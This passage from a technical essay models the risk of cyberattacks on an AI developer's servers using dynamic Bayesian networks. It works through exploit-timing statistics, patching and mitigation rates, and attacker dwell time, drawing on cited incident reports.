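More recent figures suggest that exploits now arrive faster than Frei's data could show, but they measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report on its investigations, gives a mean time to exploit of −7 days. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks the same kind of interval, gives a median of 0 days for 2026 in its *Methodology*. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws, gives a median of 80 days in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). In SC Media, Itai Goldman of the security company Miggo describes a May 2026 test that took 51 minutes to go from patch to exploit for Drupal, a system for running websites.

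| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch release | Exploitation by attackers | Exploited flaws, 2025; no sample size | Mean −7 days (estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Earliest date in lists of exploited flaws | 44 exploited flaws with 2026 identifiers | Median 0 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws added to its list in the first half of 2026 | Median 80 days |
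| SC Media | Patch release | Working exploit in a test | One flaw | 51 minutes |

Mandiant's average time to exploit has fallen for years. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021 and 32 days for 2021 to 2022. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the average reached −1 day in 2024. A negative average has to include zero-days, so it depends heavily on how many are in the sample. In Mandiant's 2023 sample, 97 of 138 flaws were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. If, for example, attackers used 70% of flaws as zero-days an average of 23 days before the patch, and the other 30% came under attack 30 days after it, the overall average would be about −7 days. Administrators would still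 have had a month to patch the second group. The two groups take different paths through the life states of a DBN, so an average over both can't supply the probabilities for either path.

The Drupal figure describes how quickly a prepared team can work. Drupal had announced the release two days in advance, and Drupal (2026) warned that exploits "might be developed within hours or days". Miggo's researchers were already watching the code with Anthropic's Claude when the patch came out. The Drop Times' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* (2026) calls the test a controlled exercise and puts the cost of using Claude at under $10. The AI got stuck once and needed a person's help. Goldman estimates that an expert without AI would have taken at least a couple of days, but he co-founded Miggo, which sells security products. Real attackers began using the flaw within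 48 hours of the patch, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-9082* (2026). The test gives a plausible lower limit on the time from "disclosed, no exploit" to "disclosed, exploit exists", for one flaw that a skilled team had picked in advance.

### The Zero Day Clock and its critics

The Zero Day Clock shows the sharpest trend, with the median time to exploit falling from 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers to 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication rises from 19% for 2018 to 54% for 2025 and 68% for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports the project's prediction that the mean time to exploit will reach one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute.

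In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) objects that the website of that name defines the clock's endpoint in two ways, as confirmed exploitation on its main page and as the availability of an exploit on another. The website's "About" page also counts public exploit code on GitHub. Jericho objects to the starting date too, because CVE records don't contain the date of disclosure. A flaw in the Sendmail mail server, disclosed in 1983, has an identifier from 1999. If a CVE record appears late, an ordinary exploit looks like a zero-day. The website counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while the commercial database VulnDB counted 89. Jericho works on VulnDB, so he has an interest in the comparison, and he concedes that he can't prove the trend is mostly a data problem without the raw data.

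The early medians have a similar problem and are likely to be too long. The project takes some of its exploitation dates from the KEV catalog of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and uses the date on which CISA added each flaw. The catalog only opened in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers first used in 2018 could enter the data as though they had waited three years. A database of exploit code supplies only some of the missing dates.

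The latest figures are likely too short because the 2026 group is incomplete. A flaw published in February 2026 and first attacked in November can't appear in a table from May. Statisticians call such data right-censored, and Cyentia explains how survival analysis handles the same problem when measuring how long vulnerabilities stay open. Here, though, the unfinished cases are missing because the dataset includes only exploited flaws.

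VulnCheck's figures show how large this effect can be. Of its 495 flaws, 116 had come under attack on or before publication and another 75 within the next 31 days. If we followed a group of flaws with this timing for only one month, 61% of the exploited ones would be zero-days by the website's definition, and the median time to exploitation would be zero days, even though attackers were no faster. That is close to the website's 68% for 2026. The same effect also explains the chart that Tom's Hardware describes, in which no 2026 flaw remains unexploited after six weeks. The chart includes only flaws that have already come under attack, so its curve has to reach zero, and it does so early for a young group.

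StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year but wrongly argues that a trimmed mean can't turn negative unless attackers use most of the flaws before disclosure. The website trims 5% from each end, so if attackers used a fifth of the flaws 100 days before disclosure and the rest five days after, the trimmed mean would be −12.5 days.

Some of the trend is probably real. The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication rose from 31% for those with 2021 identifiers to 42% for those with 2023 identifiers, and there have been years for later exploitation of these flaws to be recorded. But VulnCheck, which sorts flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared instead of by identifier, found that the share fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, while the median age of an exploited flaw fell from 120 days to 80. This method is also biased,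 because the number of CVEs is growing fast. With more young flaws to attack, the median age can fall even if the timing for each flaw stays the same.

### Flaws that nobody exploits

All these averages leave out the flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. Zero Day Clock's data covers about 1.5% of published CVEs, and the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 equaled 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period. A model that sets the time to exploit to zero days for every flaw in a network would treat all of them as immediately usable.

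The remedy is to keep two quantities separate. Let π be the probability that attackers ever exploit the flaw, and let G(t) be the share of exploited flaws that they have begun to exploit by age t. Then

P(exploited by age t) = π × G(t)

With VulnCheck's figures, π is about 0.014, and G is 0.234 on the day of publication, 0.386 after 31 days and 0.70 after a year. The probability that attackers have exploited a randomly chosen flaw is 0.3% at publication, 0.5% after a month and 1% after a year. As a check on the one-month figure, VulnCheck counts about 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days, which is 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs implied by its ratio for that period. Frei's curve gives 92% at the same age, but it measures whether an exploit exists, and an exploit can exist without anyone using it in an attack. But if the data behind the curve covered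 only flaws that eventually had an exploit, F(t) is also a timing distribution, and Abraham and Nair should have multiplied it by the probability that an exploit ever appears.

A DBN needs the probability for the next time slice, given that nothing has happened yet. For a slice that runs from age s to age t, this is

π × (G(t) − G(s)) ÷ (1 − π × G(s))

Suppose π is 0.5 for a flaw in a popular product. If attackers haven't used the flaw by the day of publication, there is a 9% chance that they will in the next month. If they don't, there is a 20% chance that they will in the rest of the first year, and the probability that they ever will has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. A model without π never lowers this probability, because it assumes that attackers will eventually use every flaw.

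The right value of π depends on the software. Content management systems such as WordPress, with its many plugins, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, but an AI developer is unlikely to run them on the servers that hold its model weights. The list also had 28 flaws in AI products, including Ollama, which serves models, and Ray, which spreads AI workloads over many machines. In attacks on the AI workflow tool Langflow, VulnCheck saw intruders collect login credentials and try to move to other machines. Catalogs also differ in which flaws they list as exploited. In March 2026, Jericho counted 1,536 exploited flaws in CISA's catalog, 4,621 in VulnCheck's and 6,810 in VulnDB, so an estimate of π can vary fourfold with the choice of catalog.

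It's also unclear how much the step from "exploit exists" to "widely shared" changes the rate of attacks. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found that exploitation starts 98 days earlier on average when exploit code comes out before the patch. In its 2023 sample, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between an exploit's public release and the timing of attacks. The studies may not conflict, since Cyentia's result concerns only code that appears before a patch. Publication and attacks may also coincide because the same flaws attract both. Until there is better evidence, one should run the model with a large effect and with no effect to see whether the answer changes.

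### The 30-day forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, publishes the scores daily. Unlike a CVSS score, an EPSS score covers a fixed period, so we can convert it to other slice lengths with the formula from the previous section. For a weekly slice, a score of 0.10 becomes 1 − 0.9^(7/30), or 2.4%.

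The score's 30-day period also limits its use. Extending a score of 0.10 over six months gives 47%, but this assumes that the score stays the same throughout. It can jump when someone publishes exploit code, or fall when nothing happens. Adding up the daily scores is worse, because successive 30-day periods overlap by 29 days. One can use the score directly for the current month, but later months require a model of how the flaw will develop, such as the life-state table, with today's score setting the starting point.

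EPSS, like the KEV lists, covers exploitation anywhere in the world. The probability that attackers use a flaw against a particular company is a separate factor. It may be close to 1 for flaws that criminals scan the whole internet for, and much lower for others. An AI developer also has to consider attackers who save a private exploit for a valuable target. Their attacks may never appear in the data that a forecast relies on.

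### Adding the calendar

Each of these tables treats a month-old flaw as equally dangerous in January and December. If AI speeds up exploit writing, that assumption fails during a single training run. The Drupal test suggests that a task that would take an expert two days now takes under an hour. The data on actual attacks show less change. VulnCheck counts roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with help from AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". But Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of exploited new flaws with CVSS scores of 7 to 10 rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often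 surfaces long after publication, so its latest counts may grow.

The number of new flaws, the probability π that attackers exploit each one, and the timing G can all change over calendar time, and a modeller should treat them separately. VulnCheck recorded 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws. A model that increased the number of flaws by 45% and left π unchanged would predict over four times the observed growth in newly exploited flaws.

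In a DBN, the date can be an input with an arrow into each flaw's life state. Its effect might be a multiplier on the hazard rate that doubles every D months:

rate in month c = starting rate × 2^(c/D)

As an illustration, suppose attackers obtain usable exploits for a developer's software at a starting rate of 0.02 a month, and a training run lasts six months. Adding up the rate over the run and putting the total into the survival formula gives:

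| Doubling time | Total over six months | Chance of at least one usable exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 | 11% |
| 12 months | 0.14 | 13% |
| 6 months | 0.17 | 16% |
| 3 months | 0.26 | 23% |

A table estimated on the first day is too low by half at the end of the run if the doubling time D is six months, and by three-quarters if D is three months. Nobody has measured D for real attacks. Capability tests give a doubling time for what AI systems can do under test conditions, but attackers also need targets, infrastructure and a reason to change methods that already work.

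When D is unknown, the modeller can make it a hidden variable shared by all flaws, so that the network can learn about it. Suppose the two extreme cases in the table, no change and doubling every three months, are initially equally likely. If one product goes six months without a usable exploit, the probability of the fast case falls only from 50% to 47%. If ten similar products do, and their exploits arrive independently given D, it falls to 20%. Giving each flaw a separate D would lose this information. It would also understate the chance of many exploits arriving together, since a general speed-up would affect every flaw at once.

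## Patching and the window of exposure

The exposure window is the period in which an attacker has a working exploit and a machine is still unprotected. It ends when the machine's owner installs the patch or applies a mitigation, which is any other measure that stops the exploit from working, such as switching off the faulty feature. A vendor can release a patch months before the owner installs it, and without a mitigation the machine stays open to attack in the meantime.

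### Released, installed, mitigated

The 2008 model of Frigault and colleagues accounts for a patch's release but not its installation. Once a vendor publishes an official fix, a CVSS factor multiplies the flaw's probability of exploitation by 0.87 on every machine. That reduction is too small for patched machines, where the attack no longer works, and too large for unpatched ones, which are no safer than before. Unpatched machines may even be in more danger, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, as Miggo's researchers did with Drupal.

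A DBN can give each event its own node. A patch is released once for everybody, so all machines share the release node, while each machine has its own nodes for installation and mitigation. Each row of the table below gives the chance that a node is true this week. The numbers are illustrative.

| Node | Situation last week | Chance of being true this week |
|---|---|---|
| Patch released | Vendor knows of the flaw, no patch yet | 0.50 |
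| Patch released | Already released | 1 |
| Patch installed | No patch released | 0 |
| Patch installed | Patch released but not installed | 0.107 |
| Patch installed | Already installed | 1 |
| Mitigation in place | Administrator knows of the flaw, no mitigation | 0.80 |
| Mitigation in place | Already in place | 0.98 |

The 0.107 corresponds to a median of 43 days to install a patch, and the 0.80 to a median of three days to apply a mitigation. The last row is below 1 because mitigations can lapse. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) warns that a later change to an organisation's controls may expose the flaw again.

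The attack step has arrows from patch installation and mitigation. If the attacker has a working exploit, the step has its full probability on a machine with neither, a tenth of that on a machine whose mitigation blocks nine attacks in ten, and zero probability on a patched machine. Patch release has an arrow to installation and needs none to the attack step. It should also have an arrow to the flaw's life state, since a published patch can speed up exploit writing.

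A model without a mitigation node can miss large differences in risk between companies. In his SC Media column, Goldman compares two companies that each take four days to install a patch. One restricts access to the vulnerable part of its system within four hours and checks that the restriction works. At an illustrative rate of 0.005 successful attacks a day while exposed, that company has a less than 0.1% chance of compromise, and the other has a 2% chance. A model that records only patches gives both 2%. The lower figure depends on the check, because a firewall rule that misses a variant of the exploit leaves the machine exposed while the model treats it as safe.

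### How long installation takes

Administrators usually test a patch before deploying it widely. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Kevin Jones, head of information security at Bayer, says it is normal to allow seven to ten days to try a patch on a few isolated systems and then extend it to internet-facing ones. Measured patching times are mostly longer, and they vary widely depending on how patching time is defined.

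Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of the company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw in the KEV catalog, up from 32 days a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The sample covers more than 13,000 organisations, and resolution time is measured from detection, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before.

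Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, contributed more than a billion records to Verizon's report. It counts every flaw on every machine as a separate case. In the year to October 2025 its customers had 527 million cases involving KEV flaws and closed 91% of them. Among the closed cases, the median time from detection to fix was 9 days.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, reports longer patching times, with medians of 87 days for flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for the rest (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). These figures come from data that the security-rating company Bitsight collected in February 2026, and Moody's cautions that patching times may have changed since.

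| Source | What it counts | Clock starts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | KEV flaws, until the organisation has fully resolved each one | Detection | 43 days |
| Qualys | KEV flaws on single machines, closed cases only | Detection | 9 days |
| Qualys | The same closed cases | KEV listing | 13 days |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on Moody's | Known exploited flaws disclosed in the previous two years | Disclosure | 87 days |
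| Infosecurity Magazine, on Moody's | Other flaws disclosed in the same period | Disclosure | 107 days |

The 9-day and 43-day figures can describe the same companies. "Full resolution" most naturally means that an organisation has fixed the flaw on every affected machine. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the full Verizon report, says that 16% of the flaws had no fix. That leaves 58% partly fixed, which makes sense only if each flaw is counted across a group of machines.

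If each machine is patched independently, at a constant rate with a median wait of 9 days, half of the companies with 20 affected machines would still have at least one unpatched on day 44. Similarly, if each machine independently has a 91% chance of ending up patched, a company with 14 of them has only a 27% chance of patching them all, close to Verizon's 26%. Real machines aren't independent, since one update tool may handle hundreds at once, but counting companies instead of machines could be enough to produce gaps of this size.

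Medians for closed cases also understate patching time because they leave out machines that nobody has patched yet. The Qualys median for closed cases is 13 days from the KEV listing. When open cases are included, it takes about 17 days for half of all cases to be closed (interpolating between the published points).

Moody's starts counting earliest. CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only after evidence of exploitation, which may surface long after disclosure. Qualys dates the first attacks on one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server to 71 days after disclosure. An organisation that patched this flaw on the day CISA listed it would therefore have taken at least 71 days by Moody's count and zero days by the Qualys count from listing.

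To estimate the chance that someone steals a file from a particular server, the relevant time is how long that server itself takes to be patched, measured from when both an exploit and a fix exist and counting vulnerabilities that are still unpatched. The Qualys survival curve comes closest to this.

### From a survival curve to a weekly probability

A survival curve for patching gives S(t), the share of cases still open t days after the clock starts, including cases that are never closed. It works like the bicycle's survival probability, except that the event is now the patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) contrasts this curve with the snapshot at the end of the year used for most patching figures. In a snapshot, a flaw found in late October counts as unfixed even though administrators have had only a few days to patch it.

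For a DBN slice that runs from day s to day t, the chance that an unpatched machine gets its patch is

1 − S(t) ÷ S(s)

When the published points are further apart than the slices, we can spread the change evenly with the power formula used earlier for attack probabilities. For the year to October 2025, the Qualys curve gives:

| Days since KEV listing | Unpatched at start | Unpatched at end | Chance of a patch per week |
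|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 85.8% | 68.1% | 21% |
| 7 to 28 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20% |
| 28 to 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 5.7% |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| 182 to 364 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The curve starts below 100% because organisations had already patched some machines by the time CISA listed the flaw. At a constant rate with a 43-day median, they would patch 10.7% of the remaining unpatched machines each week, which is too slow for the first month and much too fast afterwards. That rate would leave 0.3% of machines unpatched after a year, but in the Qualys data, about 10% of the machines that were unpatched on the day of listing were still unpatched a year later. The true share may be higher, because Qualys could not follow flaws listed late in the period for a full year.

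A modeller can build the falling patch rate into the network by splitting the "unpatched" state into age groups, as with newly disclosed flaws. But the overall rate can fall even if each machine's own rate stays constant. Suppose 90% of machines have a median wait of 14 days and the other 10% a median of 232 days, both at constant rates. After 91 days, the slower group makes up 88% of the machines still unpatched, so the overall rate has fallen sharply.

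In Qualys's data, the median time to patch office computers and similar devices is consistently under 14 days. For flaws in Cisco's network operating system, WebLogic and the Veeam backup software, the medians are 232, 125 and 116 days, because administrators have to schedule downtime. If the modeller knows what kind of machine holds the asset, a separate patching rate for each kind is better than an age-dependent average over all of them. A server that holds model weights and rarely stops could be slow to patch even in a company that patches its laptops within days.

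The table also changes from year to year. The share of cases still open 28 days after listing was 45% in the year to October 2022, then 35%, 27% and 35% in the following three years. A modeller who took the patch rates from the third year and assumed a stationary process would have been too optimistic about the fourth.

Qualys attributes the slowdown to volume, because the number of cases grew by 78% between the last two years while the median time to close, among closed cases, stayed at 9 days. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because this median can hold steady while slow cases remain open and accumulate. Other figures in the same analysis also fit the explanation poorly. The share of cases open after a week rose by 8.1 percentage points when counted from KEV listing, but by only 1.9 when counted from detection. Much of the early slowdown therefore came from late detection, or from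 fewer patches installed before the listing, rather than from slower work on flaws that administrators knew about. If workload does matter, as in the queue model by Cosandal, the patch nodes of different flaws need a common parent node for workload, because a busy month delays all of them.

### The race between attack and patch

Once a machine is exposed, the attacker and the administrator are in a race. Let a be the daily rate at which attackers would compromise the machine while it is exposed, and m the daily rate at which the administrator would patch it. If both rates are constant,

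chance of compromise before the patch = a ÷ (a + m)

Each day, a vulnerable machine has a small chance a of being compromised and a small chance m of being patched. If neither happens, it starts the next day in the same state, so uneventful days don't affect which event comes first. The probability that the machine is compromised before it is patched is therefore a ÷ (a + m).

The running example uses Verizon's median time to patch of 43 days, so m = ln 2 ÷ 43 = 0.0161 a day. It uses an illustrative attack rate of a = 0.005 a day, or about 14% a month, for a flaw that attackers are using. The chance of compromise is then 0.005 ÷ 0.0211 = 0.237.

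This assumes that the exploit and the patch appear at the same moment. Suppose instead that attackers have the exploit for seven days before any patch exists. During that week the chance of compromise is 1 − exp(−0.005 × 7) = 0.034. In the other 0.966 of cases the race starts as before, so the total is

0.034 + 0.966 × 0.237 = 0.263

Cutting the median to three days raises m to 0.231 a day and lowers the total to 0.055. Of this, 0.034 comes from the week before the patch is released, and faster patching cannot reduce it.

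CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies in June to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and let them defer lower-risk ones. The shortest deadlines are three days, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. India's computer emergency response team expects organisations to patch actively exploited, internet-facing flaws within 12 hours.

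Whole organisations patch much more slowly than this. A three-day median means that 80% of machines have the patch within a week, but according to Verizon's full report, quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), organisations at best fix 30% to 40% of KEV cases in the first week after detection. Verizon suggests that this could be a natural speed limit for patching. The data aren't enough to establish that, because they average over thousands of organisations with similar routines, and a company with one critical server and staff on call might do much better.

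Mitigation can also reduce exposure before a patch is installed. Suppose administrators still take a median of 43 days to patch, but first apply a mitigation, with a median delay of three days, that cuts the attack rate to a tenth until the patch is installed.

| Response | Compromised before the patch exists | Compromised afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, median 43 days | 0.034 | 0.229 | 0.263 |
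| Patch, median 3 days | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Patch, median 43 days, mitigation work starts on release | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| Patch, median 43 days, mitigation work starts with the first attacks | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.052 |

Totals can differ from the sum because of rounding. In the last row, slow patching with an early mitigation does slightly better than a three-day patch because the mitigation doesn't have to wait for the vendor. But defenders need to know about the attacks to apply a mitigation, and they don't know about a secret zero-day.

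The same example shows how much error comes from tracking only the patch's release. A model that treats the flaw as closed on release day would give 0.034 instead of 0.263. A model that applies the CVSS discount of 0.87 to the attack rate and never records an installation would give about 0.80 by the end of the year.

Qualys studied 52 exploited flaws and found that in 88% of cases, the first known attack anywhere in the world came before the average organisation had finished patching. This figure does not measure the chance that any one organisation fell victim.

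The same report's count of exposure-days is more useful here. One exposure-day is one vulnerable machine for one day, and multiplying the total by the attack rate *a* (attacks per machine per day) gives the expected number of successful attacks, as long as compromises are rare. For Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool, the average organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated roughly 33,000 exposure-days, of which 12,000 fell in the 30 days before disclosure. Halving the time each machine stayed vulnerable after disclosure would have removed only about a third of the total.

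### What constant rates leave out

The formula assumes an exponential waiting time for the patch, but the Qualys curve isn't exponential. If we use that curve instead, with the same a = 0.005, a machine that was unpatched on the day of listing has a 0.240 chance of compromise within a year. An exponential wait with the same median as the curve, about 22 days for these machines, gives 0.135. The difference comes from machines that stay unpatched for months. A third of the 0.240 comes after day 91, when three-quarters of the machines are already patched.

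That 0.240 is close to the simple formula's 0.237 only because two errors in the formula happen to cancel at this attack rate. Verizon's 43 days measures how long an organisation takes to finish patching, so it is too long for a typical single machine, while the exponential shape leaves out the long tail. The errors don't cancel at a lower attack rate. For a = 0.001 a day, the simple formula gives 0.058 within a year and the curve gives 0.071.

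The attack rate is unlikely to be constant either. A few state-backed groups exploited Follina first and criminal gangs followed, so machines still unpatched after months faced more attackers. Attackers also keep using old flaws. Zafran reports that 48% of KEV flaws are under almost continuous attack, and that only a fifth of these received their CVE identifiers in 2024 or 2025. A model that lets the attack rate fall with the flaw's age would therefore need evidence of such a decline for the particular product.

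Attackers also choose their targets. Consider the fleet with 90% fast machines and 10% slow ones. If attackers hit every machine equally often, at 0.005 a day, the chance of compromise is 0.09 for a fast machine and 0.63 for a slow one, or 0.145 on average. If they put the same total effort into attacking only the slow machines, the attack rate on those machines rises tenfold and their chance of compromise rises to 0.94. The fleet average falls to 0.094, so someone watching only the average would conclude that security had improved. The problem is even harder when attackers change targets in response to the patching policy.

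Finally, one flaw usually sits on many machines, and the chance that at least one of them falls depends on what they share. With ten machines, a 43-day median, the same attack rate and no week before the patch, the possible answers are far apart:

| What the ten machines share | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|
| Nothing: separate attacks, separate patch dates | 0.93 |
| One patch date, separate attacks | 0.76 |
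| One patch date, and an attack that hits all ten at once | 0.24 |

Multiplying the single-machine probabilities gives the first row. A DBN can represent the other two rows by giving the machines a shared node for the rollout day or for the attacker's campaign. The choice of shared nodes changes the answer by more than reducing the median from 43 days to three does.

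## How long the attacker stays inside

Installing a patch closes the exposure window, but an attacker who got in earlier is still inside. The attacker then looks for the asset while the defenders try to find and remove them.

### From foothold to theft

An intruder first gains control of one account or machine in the network, called a foothold, and spreads from there until they reach a machine that gives access to the asset. Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes an intrusion that began on a VPN appliance, the machine through which staff connect from outside. The attackers probably exploited a flaw in it to hijack a valid account. They then used AnyDesk, a remote-control program already present on the network, and extracted passwords from computers' memory. Patching the appliance at that point would have left them with the account, AnyDesk and the passwords.

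The table below gives the chances for the attacker's position next week. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Position this week | Outside | Foothold | Spread to other machines | Access to the asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Foothold | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.04 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Access to the asset | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The 0.04 in the lower three rows is the probability of eviction, the removal of all the intruder's access. Patching the entry flaw changes only the top row, to 1, 0, 0, 0, so it does not affect an attacker who is already inside.

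Attackers had a long head start of this kind with VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in it from early September 2026, more than two months before the vendor released a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The security company Tesorion reports that the group copied the server's directory database and took over the service that issues its login tokens. The 19 November patch fixes the flaw, but login secrets that the group has already copied keep working until administrators replace them.

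The chance of eviction also depends on where the foothold is. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network appliances, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. These appliances can't run ordinary security software, so a modeller should give a foothold there its own row with a lower chance of eviction.

### Compromised now and ever stolen

Whether the attacker is inside today and whether the attacker has ever copied the asset need separate nodes. The position table covers the first, and its left-hand column allows the attacker to return to "outside". The theft node has no such way back:

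| Stolen by last week | Attacker's access to the asset last week | Chance of being stolen by this week |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes or no | 1 |

With these tables, an attacker whom nobody evicts takes about 60 days on average to get from foothold to theft. Suppose an attacker gains a foothold today, the administrator patches the entry flaw the same day, and no other way in exists. Moving the tables forward gives:

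| Weeks after the break-in | Attacker inside now | Asset ever stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 26 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 52 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

After a year, there is an 88% chance that the network is clean and a 75% chance that the asset has been stolen. A defender can lower the chance of theft only by evicting attackers sooner. If the weekly chance of eviction were 29% instead of 4%, the final chance of theft would be 20%.

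Administrators may also believe they have evicted an attacker when they haven't. NPO Radio 1's *Hackers mogelijk nog in ICT-organisatie Justitie en Veiligheid* reports on the Dutch justice ministry's IT provider, which a suspected state group had hacked the previous summer. Documents obtained by the investigative programme Argos suggest the hackers may still be inside. The ministry says it has no indications of this.

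Suppose a clean-up has an 80% chance of working, and an intruder who survives it goes undetected for a median of 122 days. After three months without an alarm, the chance that the intruder is still there falls only from 20% to 13%. After a year without one, it is 3%. A DBN can do this calculation if it has one node for the clean-up and a hidden node for whether the attacker has gone.

### What the dwell-time figures measure

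Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before being detected. Kutscher gives a global median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage cases, and also for cases of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies as employees. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM reached nearly 400 days. (The IT workers have legitimate access from their first day, so an attack graph that starts with an exploit leaves them out.)

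Kutscher thinks the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defences. HaystackID (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Mandiant report, attributes it mostly to more espionage and IT-worker cases. The mix of cases would have to change a lot to explain the rise. If the long cases had a median of 122 days in both years and all the others a median of 10, the share of long cases would have to rise from 7% to 22%. Without the shares for both years, we can't tell how much of the rise is due to stealthier attackers.

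Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody found. If the 122-day median covers two-thirds of espionage intrusions, and nobody ever finds the other third, the median for all of them is 244 days. The start date is also uncertain. Kutscher warns that companies with only 90 days of logs can't see how a 400-day intrusion began. An investigator with no other evidence would date such a break-in to at most 90 days ago.

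*Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix* (Lahousse, 2026) describes a case of this kind at the Dutch public prosecution service. Investigators concluded that attackers had installed a backdoor on 19 June 2025 "or earlier", and the systems they broke into had no monitoring. Dutch intelligence and security agencies have since asked organisations to keep logs for at least six months, because victims often can't supply them.

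A gang that encrypts a company's files makes sure the company notices, so a short stay in that case is weak evidence of how good the defenders are at finding intruders. Someone who copies model weights has a strong reason to stay hidden. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim's own staff were not the first to find evidence of the attack, and outsiders may find no evidence of a quiet theft either.

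### The gap between detection and removal

Dwell time ends at detection, but the intruder may still have access. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that finds software flaws and warns the owners of affected systems, published a full reconstruction of an attack on its own network. An attacker broke in on the evening of 21 September 2026 through two zero-days in Zammad, DIVD's helpdesk software, according to WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026). An AI agent took over an administrator's session within 1.3 seconds of the login and soon had full control of the server.

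DIVD's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes. Staff began to respond 19 hours later and took another nine hours to close off all access. The attacker was inside for about 26 hours. The intervals add up to a little over 28 hours, so the attacker may have stopped, or lost useful access, before DIVD closed the last of it. The attacker copied the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and almost 49,000 email addresses. DIVD then switched off and rebuilt every system in its data centre. After the rebuild, "compromised now" was false but "ever stolen" was still true.

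Even the time of detection is open to interpretation. An analysis by the security company Symantec, reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), puts detection at 19 minutes into the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (2026) says DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, but DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident-response team, lists its case as opened on 22 September, which fits a response 19 hours after the alarm. The dwell time is therefore minutes if detection means the alarm, almost a day if it means a person acting on the alarm, and about three days if it means the 24 September date.

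DIVD relies mostly on volunteers, and a company with staff on duty at night might have responded much sooner. One case can't establish a typical response time, but it shows why a model needs a separate state for "detected and still inside". DIVD also credits dividing its network into segments with keeping the attacker from going deeper. In the position table, segmentation would lower the 0.30 in the foothold row. Nine days after the break-in, DIVD was still cautious about concluding that the attacker was out, writing "until we can prove otherwise we assume breach" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit*, 2026).

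### Theft against eviction

In the running example, the attacker now has a foothold. The illustrative mean time from foothold to theft is 60 days, as in the tables above, but here the whole process is one step with a constant rate of 1/60, or 0.0167 a day. Eviction also has a constant rate. The simplest assumption is that defenders remove the attacker as soon as they detect the intrusion, so a median dwell time of 14 days gives an eviction rate of ln 2 ÷ 14 = 0.0495 a day.

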